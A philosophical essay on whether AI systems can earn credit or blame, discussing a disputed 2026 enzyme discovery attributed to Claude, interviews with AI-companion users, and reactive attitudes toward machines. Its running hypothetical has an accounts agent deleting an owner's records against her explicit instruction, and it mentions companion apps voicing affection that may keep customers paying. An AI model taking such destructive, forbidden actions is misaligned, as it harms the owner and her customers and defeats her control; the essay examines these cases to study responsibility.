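Requiring authors to be accountable for their work is a sensible rule for journals, since readers need to know whom to ask about a paper. But the rule does not show that only an accountable agent can deserve credit. A scientist who dies before her paper appears can no longer answer for it, yet her achievement is no smaller. The rule therefore leaves open whether a machine could earn the same kind of credit.

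### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A dispute over a discovery in September 2026 shows why it matters whether a machine can earn credit. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's AI model Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

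Anthropic's scientists asked about 950 Claude agents to search a database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that in 21 hours the agents found more than 200,000 genes for the enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside one of the genes and wrote a report. Human scientists then carried out the laboratory experiments.

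Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the system around an enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* noted that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the results had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic announced them.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, cast doubt on this account. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The team had studied the system for many years but had not yet published its findings, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). Mestre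 said that both findings involved the same genes in the same viruses, and that Claude had been able to read parts of his team's online files and messages.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and said he could not show that it had. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes two explanations he considered. Information about his research might have reached the model through its training. He thought it more plausible that the search relied on more prior scientific knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

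Each explanation would reduce Claude's credit for a different reason. If Claude had learned of the system from Mestre's files, it would have recognised something he had already found, and he would deserve the credit. Anthropic could investigate this by looking for his documents in the training data, or by repeating the agents' search with a model trained before he shared them. If the scientists had guided the agents closely, Claude would still have found the pattern, but the scientists would deserve more of the credit. Mestre told the Anadolu news agency, in an interview reported by Sabah, that the agents had received a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had already prepared.

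Outside scientists also differed over how much the agents had contributed. Scripps News quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, who told CNN that such tools are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents had to use their own judgement about what was interesting, which he called a real shift. These views are compatible, because a research student may show real judgement in spotting an odd pattern while her supervisor deserves credit for knowing which data to search.

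It is also unclear what "Claude" would be credited with. One agent noticed the pattern while hundreds of others examined different material. Sullins held that when machines act together, people should praise or blame the group if it is autonomous. That seems reasonable here, since the search succeeded partly because many agents ruled out unpromising leads. But Anthropic's scientists assembled the group and gave it a task, so praising the group as the discoverer would leave out some of the people who made the discovery possible.

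Praise for Claude can obscure both how Claude and Anthropic's scientists should share the credit and what Anthropic owes to the Copenhagen group. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Scientists often reach the same result separately, so an overlap does not prove that anyone copied. Still, a company gains when people admire its product. Misplaced praise would not harm Claude, but it could harm a young researcher who may need credit for years of work to find his next job.

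### Is it a mistake to thank a machine?

The owner's "thank you" is a mistake only if she means it as gratitude for the agent's goodwill, since the agent had none. People thank a bus driver who has merely followed his route, and few of them are expressing a feeling. When the owner thanks the agent, she may just mean that the letter was right and that she has finished.

Thanking an AI agent is not quite a courtesy, if courtesy means consideration for someone who would notice its absence. An agent that feels nothing will not mind if its user closes the window without a word. But an employee who spent a weekend connecting the agent to suppliers' accounts might mind if he then read a message in the team's chat congratulating the software.

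The best argument for thanking machines is about the effect on the person who does it. Immanuel Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that gratitude for the long service of an old horse or dog is indirectly a duty, but one that people owe to themselves and not to the animal. He worried that treating animals callously weakens feelings that people need in dealing with one another. Someone could likewise say "please" and "thank you" to software to stay polite to people. It is uncertain whether habits carry over in this way, and saying the words hundreds of times a week to something that cannot appreciate them might equally make them mean less. Parents may still have a good reason to insist on them with a small child, who is learning how to ask for things and does not yet distinguish sharply between a voice in a speaker and a person.

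There is little harm in typing "thank you" to an AI agent, but sincere gratitude can lead customers to spend money, because people who feel grateful usually want to give something back. A customer might, for example, renew a subscription out of loyalty to the agent. This risk may be small at present, since even users of companion chatbots rarely report gratitude. But a vendor that writes "glad to help" into its agent's messages could encourage customers to feel indebted to a product they have already paid for.

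## Do machines call for new reactive attitudes?

If machines call for a new kind of reactive attitude, people with AI companions are among the most likely to have it already. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, Adrienne de Ruiter (2026) interviewed six users of Replika, an AI companion app, and five users of ChatGPT. Eight regarded their companion as a romantic partner and three as a friend. Each gave two interviews between June and October 2025, the first lasting about an hour and the second, three to eight weeks later, about half an hour.

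Their feelings shifted between Strawson's two stances, sometimes within a few sentences. Tim (the names are pseudonyms) said he kept using the app because "it" worked well, and then spoke of his deep affection for "her". He said he loved her, but also called the relationship "the perfect solution" for his situation. Chloe knew her companion was an algorithm. When it wrote something that hurt her, she could have pressed a button to get a different reply, but instead she asked it whether it really saw her that way. She said she would never press the button, because she felt she was speaking with someone.

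Forgiveness hardly came up. Sabrina said she was more forgiving when ChatGPT forgot something than when her husband did, because OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to forget between conversations, whereas her husband had not been paying attention. De Ruiter points out that this is not really forgiveness, since Sabrina did not think ChatGPT had done anything wrong. Georgia sometimes got angry when her companion gave her false information, but then she reminded herself what it was designed to do and decided that the anger was partly her own problem.

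The participants also said little about gratitude. De Ruiter suggests that some felt entitled to good company, particularly if they were paying for it. Guilt was more common. John felt guilty about falling asleep before he had told his companion about his day. Lisa, a student who treated ChatGPT as a friend, felt guilty about ordering it to summarise an article. She also felt bad about not thanking it afterwards, though a thank-you would have used up one of her limited messages. She told herself that ChatGPT would not feel bad, but then weakened this to "really won't feel that bad".

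De Ruiter's interviews with eleven people are enough to refute the claim that nobody who understands how a chatbot works could feel guilty towards it, but they cannot show how many users feel this way. Nine participants had answered calls on social media, and all eleven had to regard their companion as important, so the study left out people who had tried a companion and felt nothing. Some said they took part to share positive experiences. De Ruiter also asked directly whether participants ever felt guilty towards their companion, which may partly explain why so many talked about guilt. A larger survey could first ask people how they felt the last time a companion let them down, and only then mention particular emotions.

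De Ruiter takes the guilt to suggest that some users include their companions, to some extent, in the moral community. But guilt and resentment presuppose different things about a machine. Chloe can resent her companion only if she thinks it has a will. Lisa's guilt is a reaction to her own will, and she only has to think that ChatGPT is something she could wrong. People feel guilty about leaving a dog alone all day without thinking the dog could ever be at fault. Users' guilt is therefore poor evidence that they regard their companions as responsible.

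Lisa's guilt might also be about what sort of person she is. Sparrow (2021) argues in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* that viciousness towards robots is real viciousness, even if it never affects how someone treats people or animals. Oddly, he sees nothing to praise in being kind to a robot. De Ruiter thinks that concern for one's own character can't explain everything the participants felt. Chloe, for instance, apologised to her companion for "pushing your boundaries" after coaxing it into an erotic conversation that the app did not support.

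### What would make an attitude new?

An attitude combines a feeling with a judgement about its object. Someone who fears a dog in the road judges that it is dangerous, and the fear fits if the dog really is dangerous. Fear also prompts people to back away. Resentment likewise contains the judgement that someone showed ill will or indifference, and it prompts people to protest and to want that person to acknowledge the wrong. A new reactive attitude would have to contain a different judgement from the familiar ones, and that judgement would have to be true of some machines.

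A familiar attitude can look new when people direct it at something unusual. It may just be weaker than usual, as when a father is mildly annoyed with his six-year-old for taking the last biscuit. He still judges that she was inconsiderate, but he expects less of her than he would of an adult.

People may also be *pretending*. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* presents robots as something like pictures or puppets of people, and someone who greets a robot may be playing along with the depiction. De Ruiter discusses similar accounts, on which users treat a chatbot as a fictional character and make believe that it has feelings. These accounts fit Tim's ironic tone quite well but John's guilt less well, because people who are frightened by a horror film don't feel they have let the heroine down when they stop watching.

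An attitude can also be *misdirected*, when its judgement is true of someone other than its target. In *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA, Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes getting angry at supermarket checkouts that misread the weight of the shopping and lock until an attendant has ruled out theft. Williams recognises that these machines fairly directly reflect the company's interest in preventing losses. An honest customer is right to think that somebody has treated her as a suspect, but her complaint is against the supermarket rather than the checkout.

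Finally, people can keep an attitude that they know does not fit. A nervous passenger may know that flying is safe and still be terrified. De Ruiter cites the philosopher Peter Goldie's point that evidence does not change emotions in the way it changes beliefs. This explains why an argument about what ChatGPT can feel may not relieve Lisa's guilt, but a feeling does not become a new attitude just because it persists.

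Together, these possibilities cover nearly everything the participants described. The most unusual feature of their relationships is how quickly they switched between stances. De Ruiter explains this with the philosopher Don Ihde's idea of a *quasi-other*, a piece of technology that seems to have a character of its own until a malfunction reminds people of the machinery behind it. Switching quickly between two attitudes does not amount to having a third, although a new attitude could develop this way, as new languages have occasionally grown out of mixing existing ones.

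### Partly responsible machines

Tigard, who denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, thinks people could hold some machines partly responsible. He locates responsibility in people's practices, which already include limited responses to children, psychopaths and animals. A mother tells off a four-year-old for hitting his sister but does not expect him to behave like an adult. People despise a psychopath's cruelty even if they doubt he can see what is wrong with it. An owner scolds a dog for stealing a sausage.

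Such responses must come in degrees to match degrees of responsibility, and the philosopher Shawn Wang doubts that emotions are precise enough. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, discusses Wang's example of Heru and Henry, who both steal from Ann. Heru is slightly less capable of moral judgement than Henry, and so slightly less responsible, but Wang thinks that Ann's feelings towards them cannot differ by so little. Carty replies that human emotions are fine-grained enough. On this view, children gradually become responsible as they become appropriate objects of resentment and other reactive attitudes.

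Even if Carty is right, a machine need not fall anywhere on the scale between infancy and adulthood. A seven-year-old has some understanding of right and wrong, some self-control and some concern for others, and all three will probably grow. The accounts agent may be better than its owner at explaining why it should not have deleted her records, yet have no concern for her. Merely feeling less resentment than she would towards a human bookkeeper would not reflect this difference.

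People also respond to children with partial reactive attitudes because they expect to respond with full ones later. Carty points to another of Strawson's examples, a psychoanalyst who half-suspends his ordinary moral reactions to a patient so that he can help the patient reach a point where suspending them is no longer necessary. An owner who corrects her accounts agent usually wants it to stop deleting files and is not trying to turn it into someone she can properly resent.

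Tigard's three comparisons also support different responses to the agent. If it is like a child, the owner should explain what it did wrong and expect it to learn. If it is like a psychopath, she can despise it but should not expect it to care about her reproaches. If it is like a dog, scolding it makes sense only if the scolding works. According to de Ruiter, Tigard has also argued that AI can be exempt from reactive attitudes because it cannot show good or ill will. In that case, the dog is probably the best model, since people can scold a dog without thinking it meant them harm. But scolding a dog is a familiar response, and mostly a form of training, so Tigard's proposal extends old practices to machines without requiring a new attitude.

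### A stance between the two

Williams proposes something closer to a new attitude, a stance between Strawson's two. People who take it can appraise a machine and be personally involved with it to some extent, but they don't give it full responsibility or moral standing. For example, Williams is disturbed by ChatGPT's ability to sound truthful without any concern for truth, somewhat as one might be by a con artist. Williams thinks this reaction is to the technology itself and not merely to its makers.

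This stance contains a judgement that could be true of a machine without a will. Williams holds that ChatGPT's behaviour expresses patterns of valuing that communicate good will, ill will or indifference, "even if none of the three is actually there". An automated letter can likewise be callous even though the computer that printed it feels nothing. A reader can blame whoever wrote the letter's text, but when a chatbot misleads someone, nobody wrote the particular sentence that misled them.

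It is less clear what the stance prompts people to do. Williams compares the stance with the way people appraise art and video games. A reader may find a novel's outlook cruel, criticise it and stop reading, but she has nothing to demand of the book. If the owner took this stance, she could call the agent's conduct careless and its apology hollow. She would still need some other attitude to guide what she said to the agent next, or whether she let it access her records again.

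### Can people's attitudes change what machines are?

A more radical view is that machines count as autonomous once members of the moral community respond to their actions with reactive attitudes, so nobody has to look for a will inside the machine. But if each person's attitudes were enough, Chloe's companion would be autonomous when she felt hurt and stop being autonomous whenever she thought of it as an algorithm. If the whole community's attitudes decided the matter, there might be no answer, since about a third of participants in several early experiments refused to blame a machine at all. Even if everyone agreed, Oimann and Tollon's point about young children would apply, because a whole society can blame something that is not responsible.

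Sars (2022), in *Engineering responsibility*, gives a more cautious version. On a response-dependent account, people's practices at least partly determine who is a responsible agent. If engineers build machines that become fitting participants in those practices, they may be engineering responsibility itself. Such machines would not have to look or sound human. Sars notes that most *Star Wars* viewers easily recognise when the robot R2-D2's bleeps are indignant. The machines might not have to be conscious either, if An is right about functional emotions or Antill is right that reactive attitudes can fit machines that lack consciousness.

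Sars thinks that if such machines are likely, people should take steps in advance. De Ruiter's interview with Tim suggests one reason for concern. Tim's AI companion had brought up what would happen if he could no longer pay for his subscription. It told him that it would always think about him, which he found funny and sweet. A company can profit when customers take such messages as signs of good will. If practices partly determine what responsibility is, businesses may be changing it for reasons unrelated to fairness.

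On a response-independent account, a company can make its customers feel grateful but cannot make their gratitude fitting. On a response-dependent account, what counts as fitting could change as people get used to machines, so companies might be able to influence that too. After years of apologies from software, customers might stop expecting an apology to involve any change in behaviour, and then demand less of companies and of one another, though nobody has shown that this is happening. Sars concentrates on what engineers should do, but the people who sell an artificial companion may have just as much influence over whether it tells a customer that it will miss him.

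### Should people redesign the concept of responsibility?

Some philosophers would rather change the concept deliberately. They treat responsibility gaps as a problem for *conceptual engineering*, the study of what concepts ought to mean and not just what they mean now. For example, people could use "democracy" for any group that decides by majority vote, or only for societies that are also fairly equal socially and economically. Conceptual engineers would choose between these meanings by asking what people need the word for.

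People use the concept of responsibility to track how others have behaved, to settle who must explain what went wrong, and to teach moral norms. They also use it to work out what people deserve, to give them reasons to behave well, and to decide who should compensate a victim. Those who favour redesigning the concept argue that a meaning which avoids responsibility gaps could serve these purposes at least as well as one that creates them. If responsibility requires close control over what a machine does, nobody may be responsible when the accounts agent deletes the records despite everyone's care. If supervising and training the machine is enough, as Nyholm's account suggests, its supervisors are responsible and there is no gap.

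This works well for explanations, incentives and compensation, which don't require anyone to have done wrong, but less well for what people deserve. In an example Nyholm gives in its favour, an adult starts a bank robbery and leaves most of the work to a child. If the child seriously hurts a bystander, the adult deserves blame despite having little control over what the child did. Another example is a person who presses a button on a machine that does nothing except, very occasionally, kill someone. But the adult was already robbing a bank, and the person who pressed the button risked a life for no reason. The careful vendor did nothing comparable, so these cases do not show that it deserves blame for what its agent did.

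Galvagni and Tollon (2026), in *Engineering Responsibility in the Age of AI*, compare redesigning the concept of responsibility with preserving it, and argue that preservation is an underused but promising way to deal with responsibility gaps. One reason to agree is that gaps can serve as warnings. Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons because nobody could answer for the deaths the weapons caused. If a new definition made the supervising officer responsible for whatever the weapon did, an army could reply that somebody does answer for those deaths. But neither the weapon nor the officer's control over it would have changed, and he might have become a moral crumple zone.

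People can get most of the benefits of redesign without this drawback by saying that the careful vendor is *liable* for the loss and has to explain it, and keeping "blameworthy" for people who have done wrong. But the owner still has no attitude to take towards the agent.

### Distrust with a demand

A more specific candidate combines withdrawn trust with a demand for correction, but without resentment. It could be called *corrective distrust*. The table compares it with resentment and ordinary caution.

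| | Resentment | Corrective distrust | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Someone who has acted | A system that can follow instructions | Anything that may do harm |
| Judgement | It showed disregard for me | It had my instruction, could have followed it and did not | It may go wrong again |
| When it fits | There was disregard and no excuse | The instruction was clear and the system registered it | The risk is real |
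| What it prompts | Protest and a wish for remorse | Withdrawing permissions, saying what must change, and restoring trust when it has changed | Keeping away or adding safeguards |

Suppose that in the original version of the deletion case, the log shows that the agent registered the owner's instruction and deleted the records anyway. Corrective distrust is then fitting, whether or not the agent has a will. The owner would take away its permission to delete files and tell it to ask first. She might restore the permission once it had handled fifty trial jobs correctly. She would neither accept nor refuse its apology, because she had not wanted remorse.

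Suppose instead that the software had displayed the records as temporary files. The agent would not have knowingly gone against her instruction, so corrective distrust would not fit. Caution still would, because another misleading label could fool the agent again. Corrective distrust is therefore different from caution. It also differs from our attitude toward a ladder with a broken rung, since nobody can give a ladder an instruction.

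Corrective distrust is harder to apply the next morning, when the owner may be writing to a new copy of the model. If the product saves her correction and later copies follow it, the system as a whole can do what she demands. If it saves nothing, she can still withdraw her trust, but she has to send the demand to the vendor. The attitude therefore suits only systems that can save a correction and follow it later.

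### Does the objective stance already cover it?

A follower of Strawson could say that corrective distrust is just a form of management. The objective stance already allows people to train, restrict, talk to and even negotiate with something. On this view, when the owner tells the agent to ask before deleting files, she is adjusting it, as she would by changing a setting.

Defenders of the new attitude can answer that Strawson thought people in the objective stance could only pretend to reason, but the owner need not be pretending. If she explains that a customer needs his records for medical treatment, and the agent changes its plan because of what her explanation means, then unlike an engineer who changes a setting, she has given it a reason that bears on what it should do.

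One way to decide between these views is to ask whether the owner would mind giving the agent a false reason. Suppose the agent is more careful when she falsely tells it that a sick customer will die if the records disappear. If she said this while reasoning with a colleague, she would be deceiving him, even if it made him work more carefully. With the agent, she would probably worry only about side effects, such as the agent alarming a customer by mentioning the illness. If so, she is managing the agent by choosing whatever words produce the best behaviour, rather than reasoning with it.

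Another test is whether a silent repair would satisfy her. Suppose the vendor fixes the fault overnight and the agent never receives her complaint. If she had resented the agent, she would still want someone to acknowledge the wrong. Corrective distrust does not include that wish. Once she has good evidence that the agent will ask before deleting anything, she has everything she demanded, so the demand seems to have been only a way of getting a safer machine.

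Describing the new attitude in terms of trust doesn't seem to make it distinct from resentment or the objective stance. People feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but they just stop relying on a clock that runs slow. If the owner feels betrayed by the agent, she is close to resenting it, and the new attitude was supposed to exclude resentment. If she doesn't feel betrayed, she has only stopped relying on it, as the objective stance allows.

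More capable machines might not call for a new attitude either. Williams thinks that participants in a relationship must be able to reason with each other and to contest and shape the norms that bind them. Suppose an agent could do this. It might object that the owner's ban on touching the records conflicted with another of her orders, persuade her to change the rule, and then follow the new rule out of concern for her customers. She would then have reason to treat it as a participant, and if it broke the rule out of indifference, ordinary resentment might fit. A new attitude would be necessary only if people could hold some machines to a demand in a sense that goes beyond managing them but falls short of this kind of participation.

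Such machines may be possible, but they need not call for a new attitude. People often correct one another without resentment. An editor who finds forty mistakes in a manuscript asks the writer to fix them, and may check his spelling more closely next time, but she need not think he disregarded her. The owner can correct the agent in the same way, though the agent, unlike the writer, may not understand why the mistakes matter.

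She can take the same attitude towards the vendor in the version where everyone had been careful. She has no reason to resent the company, but she can stop relying on its product until the company explains the deletion and fixes the fault. Unlike the agent, the company has people who can understand this demand, accept or dispute it, and later be held to what they promised.
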